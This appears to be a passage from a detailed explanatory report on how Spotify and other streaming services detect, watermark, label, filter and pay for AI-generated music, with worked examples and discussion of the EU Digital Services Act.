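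These results come from simulated mixes with one codec and only two parts. The researchers didn't use stems from Suno or apply mastering, the final processing of a recording before release. Moussallam told TechRadar that Deezer's own detector currently measures how strong the AI traces are but can't identify which part they come from. He also said strong traces are starting to appear in music by human artists who use AI tools.

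No audio detector can identify every human contribution. If someone writes her own lyrics and melody and has Suno perform them, the recording is fully AI-generated even though the song isn't. In August 2026, Spotify said it could help determine clearly whether an artist profile represents a real person, which is easier than determining how much AI went into a song.

### What watermarks could add

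The peaks are an accidental by-product of a generator's design, whereas a watermark is a pattern that the company behind the generator deliberately adds while the generator makes the song. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that this makes false positives much easier to control with a watermark.

In a simplified example, a generator makes 1,000 choices between two equally good options while it produces a song, and a secret key marks one option in each pair. The generator picks the marked option slightly more often, 600 times in total. Anyone with the key can count the marked options in the song. A song made without the watermark would have about 500, and the chance of it reaching 600 is about one in seven billion.

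The operator can therefore set the false positive rate in advance rather than estimate it from a sample of human songs. At a rate of one in a million, checking 176 million human recordings would wrongly flag about 176, compared with 176,000 at 0.1%. Music is also well suited to watermarking because a generator can produce many equally good versions of a song, while text offers fewer choices and so carries weaker watermarks.

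The main problem is that watermarks work only if the companies that run the generators add them. A spammer can switch to a company that doesn't, or run an open-source generator. People may also try to remove a watermark, although a good one should survive moderate changes to the audio. A watermark is strong evidence that a track contains AI-generated audio, but its absence is no evidence that a person made the track.

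Laws could make watermarks more common. Susser and colleagues point to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026, which requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. The requirement has broad exceptions, and the authors note that it doesn't specify a technical method.

An alternative is signed metadata, such as the C2PA standard, which attaches a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made. The record is hard to forge but easy to delete. Spotify could treat a missing record as suspicious, but then every human musician would need one, including those who record in a home studio with old software.

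Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are more useful for measuring how much AI content a service contains than for judging individual pieces, with music streaming as one example. The measurement can still work if some watermarks are lost. If tests showed that 80% of watermarks survive until upload, and 40,000 of the 100,000 tracks uploaded in a day had a watermark, about 50,000 would have come from generators that use them. Spotify could make the same estimate for the 50 million tracks it excluded from recommendations, although it would miss AI music from generators that don't use watermarks.

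## What removal from recommendations does to a track

When Spotify stops recommending a track, how many plays it loses depends on how listeners were finding it. A song that fans look up by name may lose few plays, while an anonymous rain recording may lose nearly all of them.

### How a recommender chooses songs

Spotify can't compare more than 100 million tracks in detail each time someone opens the app, so large recommendation systems like this usually work in stages. They gather perhaps a few hundred candidates, rank them for one listener, and apply rules that remove or rearrange some of them.

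Many candidates come from collaborative filtering, which finds songs that the same people play or put on the same playlists. Suppose 1,000 playlists contain song A, 400 contain song B, and 200 contain both. A common measure of similarity divides the number of shared playlists by the square root of the two totals multiplied together:

similarity = 200 ÷ √(1,000 × 400) ≈ 0.32

A new song on only four playlists, two of which also contain song A, gets a similarity of 2 ÷ √(1,000 × 4), or about 0.03. It is unlikely to become a candidate for A's listeners, even though half of its playlists include A.

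Audio similarity helps Spotify recommend new songs because it doesn't depend on anyone having played them. According to Digital Tattoo's *What's in My "Stream"?*, an explainer from the University of British Columbia, Spotify builds a profile of each song from its tone, timbre, harmony and tempo, and adds what blogs and websites have written about it. Audio similarity can also help spammers, since a generated piano piece that sounds like popular study music could become a candidate for recommendation before it has any listeners.

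The system then ranks the candidates by predicting how much a particular listener will like each one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems* describes a way to improve such predictions that Mounia Lalmas and her team at Spotify presented in 2022. Their model separates a person's recent listening, which changes quickly, from their all-time listening, which changes slowly. A jazz fan who has played children's songs all week should still get some jazz.

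Rules can then override the ranking. A rule might allow only two songs by the same artist, remove songs the listener has blocked, or remove everything the spam filter has tagged. In an interview with two members of its Trust and Safety team, Spotify said it combines its editors' expertise with many signals and systems, but it hasn't explained at which stage the spam filter acts.

### Exclusion and lower ranking

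Spotify could remove flagged tracks before it gathers candidates for recommendation, or it could filter them out at the end. Filtering at the end leaves fewer candidates to choose from. If 50 of 500 are spam, only 450 remain. Listeners would rarely notice the difference, as long as Spotify applies the filter everywhere.

Spotify keeps music by AI Personas, artist profiles with AI-generated identities, out of a listener's recommendations unless, for example, the listener follows AI Personas. Because this rule depends on the listener, Spotify probably applies it late in the recommendation process. It has announced no such exception for spam tracks, so it could remove them from the pool of candidate tracks for everyone.

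Excluded tracks may still affect what Spotify recommends. If a spammer makes a playlist of his own tracks and three hits, collaborative filtering could treat the playlist as evidence that the three hits belong together. To prevent this, Spotify would have to ignore the playlist as well as the tracks.

Excluding a song from recommendations is stricter than lowering its rank, because a lower-ranked song can still reach the listeners it suits best. Skips and other signs of disinterest may lead Spotify to give a song lower priority in future recommendations, according to Ari's Take's *How To (Officially) Report Shady Spotify Playlists*. Suppose a playlist has 30 places, and a song ranks 20th for one listener and fifth for another, who loves the genre. A penalty of 20 places moves the song to 40th for the first listener, who no longer gets it, and to 25th for the second, who still does. If Spotify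 excludes the song, neither listener gets it.

Houghton blurs this distinction by writing that Spotify was "downgrading" the 50 million tracks. When Spotify announced the filter, it said it would stop recommending them.

### Where people can still find an excluded track

Spotify hasn't published a full list of the places that exclusion affects. The table combines Spotify's statements with inferences from the fact that the track is still on the service.

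| Place | Does an excluded track appear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discover Weekly and Release Radar | No | Houghton names both |
| Playlists by Spotify's editors | No | Spotify says its editors leave out slop and spam |
| Home feed | Probably not | Spotify describes it as a place for recommendations |
| Songs that play after an album or playlist ends | Probably not | Spotify chooses them automatically |
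| Search | Probably, but perhaps lower down | Spotify also recommends music in search results |
| Artist's page and direct links | Almost certainly | The track is still on the service |
| Listeners' own playlists | Almost certainly | Listeners choose the tracks |

The effect on search is the least clear. *Understanding recommendations on Spotify*, updated in March 2026, lists search results alongside the Home feed and playlists as places where Spotify generates recommendations. Someone who types an excluded track's exact title and artist will probably find it. But thousands of tracks could match a search for "rain sounds", which Spotify has to rank. If it puts excluded tracks at the bottom, hardly anyone will see them, and spammers who depend on popular search terms will lose much of their remaining audience, as will honest producers of rain recordings whom the filter has flagged by mistake.

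Spotify has been clearer about AI Personas. It said in August that their badge would appear in search and beside tracks in playlists, so their music must still appear in both. Geudens (2026) also notes in *Music platforms are betting on human slop* that people can search for and follow these artists.

Release Radar normally includes new songs by artists a listener follows. Someone who follows an AI Persona can still get its music in recommendations, but Spotify has announced no such exception for tracks that the spam filter excludes. If there is none, a human musician whose new single the filter wrongly flags can't reach even her own followers through Release Radar.

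An excluded track could still reach people who aren't looking for it if Spotify recommends a popular listener-made playlist that contains it. Spotify's action against "spammy playlist networks" should make this harder for spammers, though it can't do much to stop ordinary listeners from adding flagged songs they like to their playlists.

### Whether excluded tracks still earn royalties

Excluded tracks almost certainly still earn royalties when real people play them. Houghton writes that Spotify pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of AI music, and Spotify said in 2025 that it pays royalties "based on listener engagement", whatever tools people used to make the music. Neither statement is specifically about excluded tracks, but Spotify has described the filter only as a way to stop recommending tracks, and withholding payment would be a separate penalty.

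Exclusion can still cost a track all its royalties because of the 1,000-stream minimum. For example, a track with 1,500 streams a year, 60% of them from recommendations, would drop to 600 streams and earn nothing.

Schlinger writes that Spotify now presents this contested minimum as a defence against AI slop, because probable AI tracks miss it ten times as often as others. For that to be true, at most 10% of the other tracks can miss it, since ten times any larger share would exceed 100%. Yet in the Chicago study, 64% of recent human-made tracks had never reached 1,000 plays. Spotify may have compared AI tracks with a narrower group, such as tracks by established artists, or worded the comparison loosely. Its filter may also have pushed some AI tracks below the minimum.

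### A map of 33 million tracks

The Chicago study contains the most detailed public map of the songs that Spotify suggests after other songs. Wu and colleagues used an interface that anyone could query without an account. They started with 200,000 tracks from Spotify's official playlists, covering 75 countries. They looked up the suggestions for each track, and also added other songs by the same artists. They then repeated this for the tracks they found until no new ones appeared. After two weeks, they had about 65 million tracks.

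The researchers kept the core of the network, 33 million tracks that can all be reached from one another by following suggestions. This core has 3.5 billion links, or just over 100 suggestions per track. Each of the other connected groups had fewer than 20 tracks.

AI tracks made up only 1.2% of this core, but they were clustered together. Of the AI tracks, 93% led to other AI tracks (97%, according to a caption in the same paper), while 84% of human-made tracks led to no AI tracks. The average AI track led to 36 others, which made up nearly 40% of its suggestions. The pattern remained when the researchers left out links between songs by the same artist.

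To test whether genre explains the clustering, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a suggested track is AI-generated:

log-odds = −5.173 + 4.555 × A + 0.623 × G

A is 1 if the starting track is AI-generated and 0 if it isn't, and G is the similarity of the two tracks' genres. If G runs from 0 to 1, the equation gives these chances that a suggestion is AI-generated:

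| Starting track | Genres not similar | Genres fully similar |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| AI-generated | 35% | 50% |

Genre makes some difference, but far less than whether the starting track is AI-generated. The researchers suggest that AI tracks resemble one another because most come from a few generators. Another possible reason is that the same people or bots play many AI tracks, which collaborative filtering would treat as shared taste.

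Wu and colleagues also simulated 500,000 people who let Spotify choose their music for an hour. Each listener began with a popular human-made song and followed 20 suggestions at random. Only 4.4% reached any AI music, but after one AI track, the next had a 39% chance of also being AI-generated.

The 39% figure, which the researchers call alarming, affects few listeners. At that rate, a run of AI tracks lasts about 1.65 songs on average, so AI music was roughly 0.4% of what the simulated listeners heard. The study estimates that AI music received a similar share of Spotify's payouts, 0.3%. The simulation used non-personalised suggestions, though, so a real listener who enjoys AI music might get much more of it.

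The study can't show what the spam filter did, because it contains only one map. The paper also gives two end dates for the data, November 2025 in the detailed account of the method and May 2026 elsewhere. November is more likely, because so few of the tracks are newer than July 2025. The filter had barely started in November.

A second map could help identify tracks that Spotify has excluded. When Spotify excludes a track, the links to it should disappear, but its links to other songs could remain because Spotify still has to choose something to play next. The track would then drop out of the connected group. Ordinary tracks can lose their links too, so researchers would have to look for sudden losses, such as hundreds of tracks by one uploader dropping out at once. The interface may still be open to researchers. When Wu and colleagues warned Spotify that people could use it to extract data,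 the company replied that this had no significant security impact.

### How to measure the filter's effect

Spotify could measure the effect more directly, because it knows whether someone found a track through a recommendation. Simply comparing a track's streams before and after exclusion would probably overstate the effect, because most new tracks lose listeners after a few weeks anyway and the filter selects tracks that people were already skipping.

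Spotify could solve this by leaving a random 1% of newly flagged tracks in recommendations for an extra month. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Average monthly streams | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded tracks | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| Flagged tracks still in recommendations | 100 | 80 | −20 |

Excluded tracks lost 70 streams each, but they would have lost 20 anyway, so exclusion reduced streams by 50 per track. A simple before-and-after comparison would also mix the filter's effect with that of Spotify's other updates to its recommendation system, whereas here those updates would apply to both groups.

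Skip rates could show whether listeners benefited, but they may hardly change. Suppose people skip 40% of the legitimate songs that Spotify recommends and 70% of the slop. If slop was 1% of recommended plays, removing all of it would reduce the overall skip rate from 40.3% to 40%. If it was 10%, the rate would fall from 43% to 40%. A fall of three percentage points would be good evidence that slop had displaced a lot of other music, if the other updates didn't cause it.

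The effect of removal also depends on how much of a track's listening comes from recommendations. If a third of its streams come from them, removal can't immediately reduce its streams by more than a third. The loss could grow over time, because some people who would have discovered the track would have saved it and replayed it. The share from recommendations is probably small for a famous band and large for background music, which few people look up by artist.

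Spotify doesn't appear to have published any of these figures for the 50 million tracks. The closest figure comes from the interview with its Trust and Safety staff, which says that tens of billions of "discoveries" happen on the service every month. That number isn't a share of listening, and it isn't specific to slop.

### What uploaders learn about an exclusion

When Spotify announced the filter in 2025, it didn't mention notifying uploaders or letting them appeal, and it doesn't seem to have published a procedure since. A musician may therefore have to work out that Spotify has excluded her song. Spotify for Artists, the company's dashboard for musicians, shows where streams come from. If streams from personalised playlists suddenly fall to almost nothing, exclusion is a likely cause, but a gradual decline could just mean a lower rank.

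Spotify offers more when its reviewers give artists an AI Persona badge. It notifies them and lets them appeal. According to AWAL's *Spotify Artificial Activity Appeals Process*, it also notifies artists through Spotify for Artists about artificial streams. When an appeal is appropriate, AWAL, which distributes music for independent artists, gives them a form that asks what marketing they did.

Such a form works for a musician who bought promotion from a company that used bots, but it wouldn't work for a pianist whose 555 recordings looked like spam, because she would need to show how she made them.

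Even when Spotify removes a release for artificial streaming, an appeal may not achieve much. RouteNote tells its customers that these decisions are generally final and that it can't dispute them on their behalf. Some artists have succeeded by appealing to Spotify directly. A musician whose track was excluded from recommendations could try the same, but she would first have to know it had been excluded.

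### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, may give some uploaders a right to an explanation. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts the visibility of something they provided because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. This applies whether the service removes the content or demotes it and leaves it online.

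The statement has to include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the term the content broke, and how to challenge the decision, so "Your track has a low quality score" would not be enough.

The Act makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which its introductory text links to intentional manipulation of a service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Much music spam fits that description. Without the exception, Spotify might have to tell someone who uploaded 6,000 fake rain recordings how it detected them.

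Whether Article 17 covers Spotify's music catalogue is debatable. The article applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. Podcasts and listeners' playlists easily fit this definition. Music arrives through distributors under licence, so Spotify could argue that it is more like a shop that chooses its stock. But Spotify receives around 100,000 tracks a day and doesn't choose most of them individually, which looks much more like hosting. The argument for coverage is therefore stronger for uploads through open distributors than for albums that Spotify licenses from a major label.

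If the Act does cover the catalogue, the right to an explanation depends on why Spotify excluded the track.

| Excluded track | Does Article 17 require reasons? |
|---|---|
| One of thousands with misleading titles, uploaded to collect royalties | Probably not, because of the exception |
| A dull AI song that breaks none of Spotify's terms | Probably not, because Spotify is only choosing what to recommend |
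| An honest recording that the filter wrongly flags as spam | Probably yes |

The musician in the last row has the best claim to an explanation but may be the least likely to receive one, because Spotify doesn't know it has made a mistake. If Spotify applies the exception to everything the filter flags as spam, it will also fail to notify people the exception doesn't cover. It could avoid this by notifying every uploader unless the evidence against them is very clear.

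The second row is also open to dispute. Spotify hasn't defined slop, so it's hard to tell whether the company excludes such a song because the song breaks a rule or because listeners are expected to dislike it. The less clearly Spotify separates slop from spam, the harder it is for an uploader to know whether she has a right to reasons for the exclusion.

Article 17 applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details. Spotify deals with the distributor and may not know how to reach a musician who has never registered with Spotify for Artists. It could send the reasons to the distributor, but the distributor might not pass them on. The Act protects users in the EU, so a musician in Nashville probably couldn't rely on it.

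Article 20 gives users of online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute content to the public, a right to complain about such restrictions. Complaints must be free, and platforms must accept them for at least six months after informing the user of the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so Spotify couldn't leave the decision entirely to the system that flagged the track. Article 20 itself has no exception for high-volume content, but a musician who never hears that a track was excluded is unlikely to complain.

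Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms which main criteria determine what they recommend, why some matter more than others, and how users can change the results. This could require Spotify to disclose that it uses upload patterns or AI detection, if these are among its most important criteria. It wouldn't require Spotify to publish its thresholds or tell a musician whether it has excluded her song.

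The Act could also help outsiders measure the filter. Platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. If Spotify submitted one for every exclusion that Article 17 covers, researchers could count them by date and reason. The count would omit tracks that fall under the exception for deceptive content, so it would cover mainly disputed cases and leave out most of the 50 million.

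## Badges for AI artists and credits for AI use

Spotify judges whether a track is slop or spam separately from whether the artist's public identity is real. A track that passes the spam filter may therefore still lose its recommendations because the person shown on the artist's profile isn't real. Spotify mostly relies on artists to disclose how they made the music.

| Question | Who answers it | What listeners see | Effect on recommendations |
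|---|---|---|---|
| Is the track slop or spam? | Spotify's filter | No label that Spotify has announced | Spotify stops recommending it |
| Is the artist's public identity AI-generated? | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | AI Persona badge | Spotify excludes the artist's music by default |
| How did the artist make the music? | The artist, through a distributor | AI Credits | None, according to Spotify |

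Whether an artist is real doesn't determine whether their music is spam, since a real guitarist can upload spam and an invented singer can release a carefully made album. Tubefilter blurred this distinction when it wrote that Spotify watches for accounts that are "too generated". The executive it quoted had spoken only of slop, spam and low-effort content.

### How Spotify labels AI Personas

The AI Persona badge is meant for acts like the Velvet Sundown. In the summer of 2025 this AI project, posing as a human band, gained millions of streams within weeks, and its songs appeared in people's Discover Weekly playlists, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) notes that the project's creators had distributed AI-generated photos of the imaginary musicians.

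Spotify defines an AI Persona as an artist whose public identity is a photorealistic, AI-generated human. To decide who qualifies, it looks at the artist's name and at images such as the profile picture and album artwork. Hypebot's guide for musicians, *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), gave the same definition in mid-November.

Since 11 August 2026, artists have been able to declare themselves AI Personas through a setting in Spotify for Artists. They can't undo this without contacting Spotify. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, starting with those above an audience threshold that it hasn't published. These reviews use both people and detection software, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*. Listeners were to start seeing the badges in mid-September, with "AI Persona" for artists who disclosed it and "Likely AI Persona" for those Spotify identified itself.

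When Spotify applies a badge, it notifies the artist, who can confirm it or appeal. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision and may review a profile again if the name, picture or biography changes. It hasn't said what evidence would win an appeal, how long a decision takes or whether it recommends the music in the meantime. The Next Web says artists are told of a "pending" label, but on its help page Spotify commits only to notifying them after it has applied one. A real singer with unusually polished photos could therefore lose her recommendations before she can object.

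Reviewing artists with larger audiences first makes sense, because a mistaken impression of them affects the most people. But a new AI act can then be recommended until it is popular enough for a review. The Velvet Sundown grew so fast that it might have gained much of its audience before anyone reviewed it.

The threshold also discourages disclosure. An invented singer with 200 listeners loses her recommendations at once if her creator discloses that she is AI, but may keep them for months if the creator doesn't. If Spotify does identify an undisclosed persona, the only extra consequence it has announced is the word "Likely" in the label. Spotify has promised to let listeners report suspected AI Personas, which could bring smaller profiles to its attention.

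The exclusion doesn't apply to listeners who show "intentional engagement signals", such as following an AI Persona. Spotify gives following only as an example, so saving a song might count too, though Michigan Public described following and searching as the only ways to get this music. It's also unclear whether following one AI Persona leads Spotify to recommend others. The marketing news site PPC Land pointed out that listeners now have to find an AI Persona before Spotify can recommend it.

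### Thousands of labels, but few public disputes

By October Spotify had labelled thousands of profiles. The Chicago study's figures imply that roughly 350,000 artists have released AI music since January 2024, so even 9,000 labels would cover less than 3% of them. Spotify didn't necessarily miss the rest, because the study counted anyone with at least one AI track, including real people. Most AI artists also have hardly any listeners, and many may have no human face on their profiles.

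Music by the act Qajar Jazz has no AI label on Spotify, although its YouTube videos carry one in the fine print and two outside trackers, SoullessMusic and SlopTracker, detect the music as AI-generated, 404 Media reported. Many YouTube commenters seem to think real people made it. The trackers' results concern only the music, so they don't show that the act meets Spotify's definition of an AI Persona.

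No musician seems to have publicly contested an AI Persona badge. That is mildly encouraging, since a real musician with a large audience would have good reason to complain about one. But the badges are only a few months old, and Spotify hasn't published how many artists have appealed or how many succeeded.

### Verified by Spotify

The arguments so far have been about Verified by Spotify, a badge introduced on 30 April 2026 that marks artists the company has confirmed as real people rather than AI. An artist needs steady listener activity, a record of following Spotify's rules and signs of a real presence on and off the service, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts, according to That Eric Alper's *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists*. Spotify uses automated checks, and people review the results. Profiles that seem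 to represent mainly "AI-generated or AI-persona artists" don't qualify.

Houghton explained that a verified singer can use AI in her music and keep Spotify's badge as long as she presents herself authentically. The badge therefore doesn't indicate whether a person or AI created a song, although CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* told readers that it does.

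Wieduwilt (2026), in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, argues that reviewers apply the AI rule inconsistently. Spotify verified an act named angelbaby but not ai.mogen, a clone of the musician Imogen Heap's voice made with her consent. However, Wieduwilt reports that Spotify uses 10,000 monthly listeners and 1,000 followers as a filter for its review queue. Ai.mogen had only 8,529 monthly listeners, so Spotify may not have reviewed it.

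Spotify said in August that its verified artists made up more than 99% of those that listeners search for. By October it had verified over 300,000. The Chicago study's figures imply that about 2.4 million human artists have released music since January 2024. Even if every verified artist were among those 2.4 million, about seven in eight would have no badge. The lack of a Verified badge is therefore very weak evidence that an artist is AI, especially for a beginner who hasn't played any concerts.

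### AI Credits and the DDEX standard

AI Credits show how an artist used AI in a song. They can cover lyrics, vocals, instrumentals or production, according to iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks*. A credit for one of these doesn't imply that AI made the whole song. Listeners can find the credits in the song details in Spotify's mobile app.

Artists report their use of AI to a distributor or label, which passes the information to Spotify with the rest of the metadata. DDEX, a standards body for music data, developed a common format so that all the companies record it in the same way. The Next Web counts 16 distributors and labels that supported the format at launch, although Spotify's announcement in September 2025 lists 19. Universal and Warner expressed support without joining that group. A year later Spotify was still extending the credits to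 more distributors, so some musicians who want to disclose their use of AI may not be able to.

CD Baby and Soundrop, two of the companies on Spotify's list, still prohibited AI music when the Chicago researchers tested them in late 2025. A customer who had uploaded a fully AI-generated song could not have credited it honestly without admitting to breaking the distributor's rules.

In August Spotify reported that artists were submitting tens of thousands of AI credits a day. One song can have several credits, so they may cover far fewer songs. For example, 30,000 credits at three per song would cover 10,000 songs. Deezer was receiving about 90,000 AI tracks a day at the time, so a large share of AI music probably reaches Spotify without an AI credit.

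Since the credits are voluntary, a song without one could still be entirely AI-generated. The credits are most useful for learning how musicians use AI when they are willing to disclose it. Someone who uploads thousands of songs to collect royalties has nothing to gain from adding credits.

### Artist Profile Protection and voice clones

An artist's page can also fill up with music by someone else. An uploader enters a known musician's name, and the streaming service adds the release to that musician's profile. This can happen by mistake when two artists share a name, but some uploaders do it deliberately to reach the musician's audience.

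Artist Profile Protection lets a musician refuse releases wrongly credited to her before they appear on her page. Without it, she has to rely mainly on reporting a "content mismatch", which Spotify promised in 2025 to handle faster and to accept even before a song's release. Approval in advance is better because fans never see the false release, but it requires somebody to manage the profile. For a musician who has died, such as SOPHIE, that would have to be an estate or a label, and a band that split up decades ago may have nobody to do it.

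The tool protects a musician's page, but if someone clones her voice and releases the song under an invented name, it never enters her approval queue. A separate Spotify rule from September 2025 covers this case. It allows vocal impersonation in music only if the impersonated artist has authorised it, whether the imitator used AI or another method. An unauthorised clone breaks this rule even if the song carries an AI credit.

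Spotify said the policy clarifies how it handles "claims" about voice clones, which suggests that the artist usually has to find the song and complain. This is manageable for a star whose fans will alert her, but harder for a little-known singer.

### Four cases under the rules

The following table applies these rules to four artists.

| Case | AI Persona badge | Verified badge | AI Credits | Recommendations |
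|---|---|---|---|---|
| A singer records over an AI backing track | No | Possible | Voluntary | Yes, unless the spam filter flags the track |
| A real person releases fully AI-generated songs under her own name and face | No | Unclear | Voluntary | Yes, unless the spam filter flags the tracks |
| An invented singer has a photorealistic AI-generated face | Yes, once disclosed or reviewed | No | Voluntary | Not by default after Spotify applies the badge |
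| Someone releases a song with an unauthorised voice clone | Depends on the profile | No, if the profile deceives listeners | Irrelevant to the ban | No, because Spotify prohibits the song |

The singer with the AI backing track hasn't broken any of the published rules, but a detector could still mistake her song for a fully AI-generated one. Deezer's detector flagged nearly all mixes of this kind in the company's experiment, and Spotify's tools may do the same. Spotify hasn't said how much such a result would count against her, or whether crediting AI for the instrumentals would correct it.

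The verification rules exclude "AI-generated artists", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers a real person who releases fully AI-generated songs. She qualifies if it refers only to an artist's identity, because she is real and doesn't hide who she is, but not if it also covers artists whose music is mostly AI-generated. Spotify describes the badge as a sign of a real human presenting themselves authentically, which supports the first reading. But under that reading, "AI-generated" would add little to "AI-persona" in the same phrase.

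The invented singer is the clearest case, but her creator can probably avoid the badge by replacing her face with a cartoon or a photo of a mountain, since neither is a photorealistic human. The songs and invented name could stay the same. Spotify's policy is to review profiles again after such changes, but whether it would then remove a badge is unclear. Human musicians can also fall under the definition. If a composer plays every note herself but uses an AI-generated portrait of a woman who doesn't exist, her profile fits the definition as well as the Velvet Sundown's does.

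It is hard to decide how close an imitation must be for the voice-clone rule to apply. The rule isn't limited to AI, so it could in principle cover a tribute singer who sounds very like the original. Many singers also sound alike without trying. Spotify's announcement doesn't set a test for similarity or say who can authorise a clone of a dead singer.

### Whether Spotify still treats all music equally

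In September 2025 Spotify said it treated all music equally, regardless of the tools used to make it. In 2026 it began excluding AI Personas from recommendations, and in October it listed AI detection among the signals its spam filter uses. Paul quotes Spotify's aim of recommending "more music made by authentic, human artists".

Spotify responds that the AI Persona badge concerns the artist's identity, not how the music was made, and this is true of the rule itself. If two people release the same Suno song, one under her own face and the other under an AI-generated one, only the second gets a badge. She keeps it even if she replaces the song with one she recorded on a real piano.

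In practice, though, the exclusion mostly affects AI music, because much of the music on these profiles is probably AI-generated, as Carman noted. The rule also doesn't cover all invented identities. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) mentions Johan Röhr, a regular on Spotify's official playlists, who has released music under at least 656 pseudonyms. Those names don't meet the definition unless they come with photorealistic AI-generated faces. Listeners who want to know who made the music might feel just as misled by a pseudonym, but Spotify's policy responds to a narrower complaint from people who thought an artist was human and then learned the persona was AI-generated.

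The distinction between identity and method doesn't help with the spam filter, because AI detectors measure method. Suppose the filter excludes tracks that score 10 or more points, and two tracks each score 8 for their upload patterns and skip rates. If one also gets 3 points for a positive AI result, Spotify excludes it and continues to recommend the other. These numbers are hypothetical, but any added weight for AI use will sometimes exclude a track that Spotify would otherwise recommend.

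Spotify could reply that it uses AI only as evidence of slop, because AI tracks are more often mass-produced, and doesn't penalise AI itself. That's a reasonable way to build a filter, but it means a careful musician who uses Suno can show fewer other suspicious signs before being filtered out than one who uses a guitar. Spotify therefore isn't treating musicians equally regardless of their tools.

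The 2025 promise may have covered only royalties, because it came in a sentence about them. Spotify may still be keeping it in that sense, as it doesn't seem to have announced lower pay for AI music since. But the same announcement said that Spotify wouldn't down-rank tracks for disclosing how people made them, so musicians had some reason to expect neutral recommendations too.

Spotify could find out how much the tools matter by running its filter again without the AI detectors. If the filter still excluded nearly all of the 50 million tracks, the detectors would have had little effect. If it excluded only 30 million, the other 20 million would have lost their recommendations partly because they seemed to be made with AI.

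## How Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music and YouTube Music treat AI tracks

Spotify's rules mostly concern spam and invented identities. Deezer and Tidal act on how a recording was made, and both use software to find fully AI-generated tracks. Apple Music and YouTube Music rely mainly on music suppliers to disclose AI use. The table compares how the five services treated AI tracks in early December 2026.

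| Service | How it identifies AI tracks | Label for listeners | Recommends them? | Pays royalties? | Deletes them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Its own detector | Yes, on albums | No | Yes, for genuine streams | If linked to fraud or unplayed for six months, under a plan from July |
| Tidal | An outside detector and distributors' metadata | Yes | Yes, unless the listener turns AI music off | No | All of them, from 9 December |
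| Apple Music | Tags from labels and distributors | Promised for late 2026 | Apparently | Apparently | No general rule announced |
| YouTube Music | Disclosure by uploaders | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently only as spam |
| Spotify | Voluntary credits, and AI detectors as one signal of slop | Voluntary credits and AI Persona badges | Yes, unless it flags them as slop or spam or they come from an AI Persona | Yes | For serious or repeated violations |

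The entries for Deezer and Tidal cover only fully AI-generated tracks. Apple's tags also cover AI-assisted ones.

### How much AI music Deezer receives

Deezer publishes more data than the others. It has run its detector since January 2025 and labelled AI music since June 2025. The table combines figures from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

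| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | About 90,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Under 90,000 on peak days |

Nearly all the growth in uploads came from AI tracks. The Next Web wrote that AI songs made up more than half of uploads in June as a whole. According to Deezer's own notes, this was true on peak days, so the monthly share may have been slightly lower.

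People play very little AI-generated music. Deezer says fully AI-generated tracks account for 1–3% of its streams, and it judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. If the same rate still applies, genuine plays of AI music make up about 0.15–0.45% of all Deezer streams. This is close to the Chicago study's estimate that AI music received about 0.3% of Spotify's payouts.

Deezer says the share is so low because it keeps AI tracks out of recommendations, but that can't be the whole explanation. Apple Music has announced no such exclusion, yet fully AI-generated music gets less than 0.5% of listening there, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026). Most AI tracks would probably have few listeners even if Deezer recommended them.

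The 85% figure is the share of streams that are fraudulent, not the share of tracks. The Next Web's headline says most of the AI music uploaded to Deezer is fraud, but a few tracks played heavily by bots could account for most of the fraudulent streams while millions of others have no plays. Deezer says fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI tracks, which may be true, but the stream figures don't prove it.

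Most streaming fraud on Deezer doesn't involve fully AI-generated music. Fraudulent streams made up 8% of all streams in 2025. Even if AI tracks received 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points, or about a third of the fraud. Deleting every AI track would therefore leave most of the fraud in place, and some fraudsters who had used AI tracks would presumably switch to other recordings.

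### What Deezer does with the tracks it detects

Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It excluded more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026 and has tagged over 14 million albums, according to its 13 October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

Deezer had reported 13.4 million detected tracks for 2025, which leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026. That's almost 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 a day arriving at the peak. The most likely explanation is that Deezer also found AI tracks among older uploads, perhaps after improving its detector, although the two totals may not measure the same thing.

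The tracks Deezer excludes can still earn money. Deezer withholds royalties for fraudulent streams of any track, AI or not, but pays for genuine streams. Someone who uploads a Suno song and has 5,000 real listeners gets paid, as they would on Spotify.

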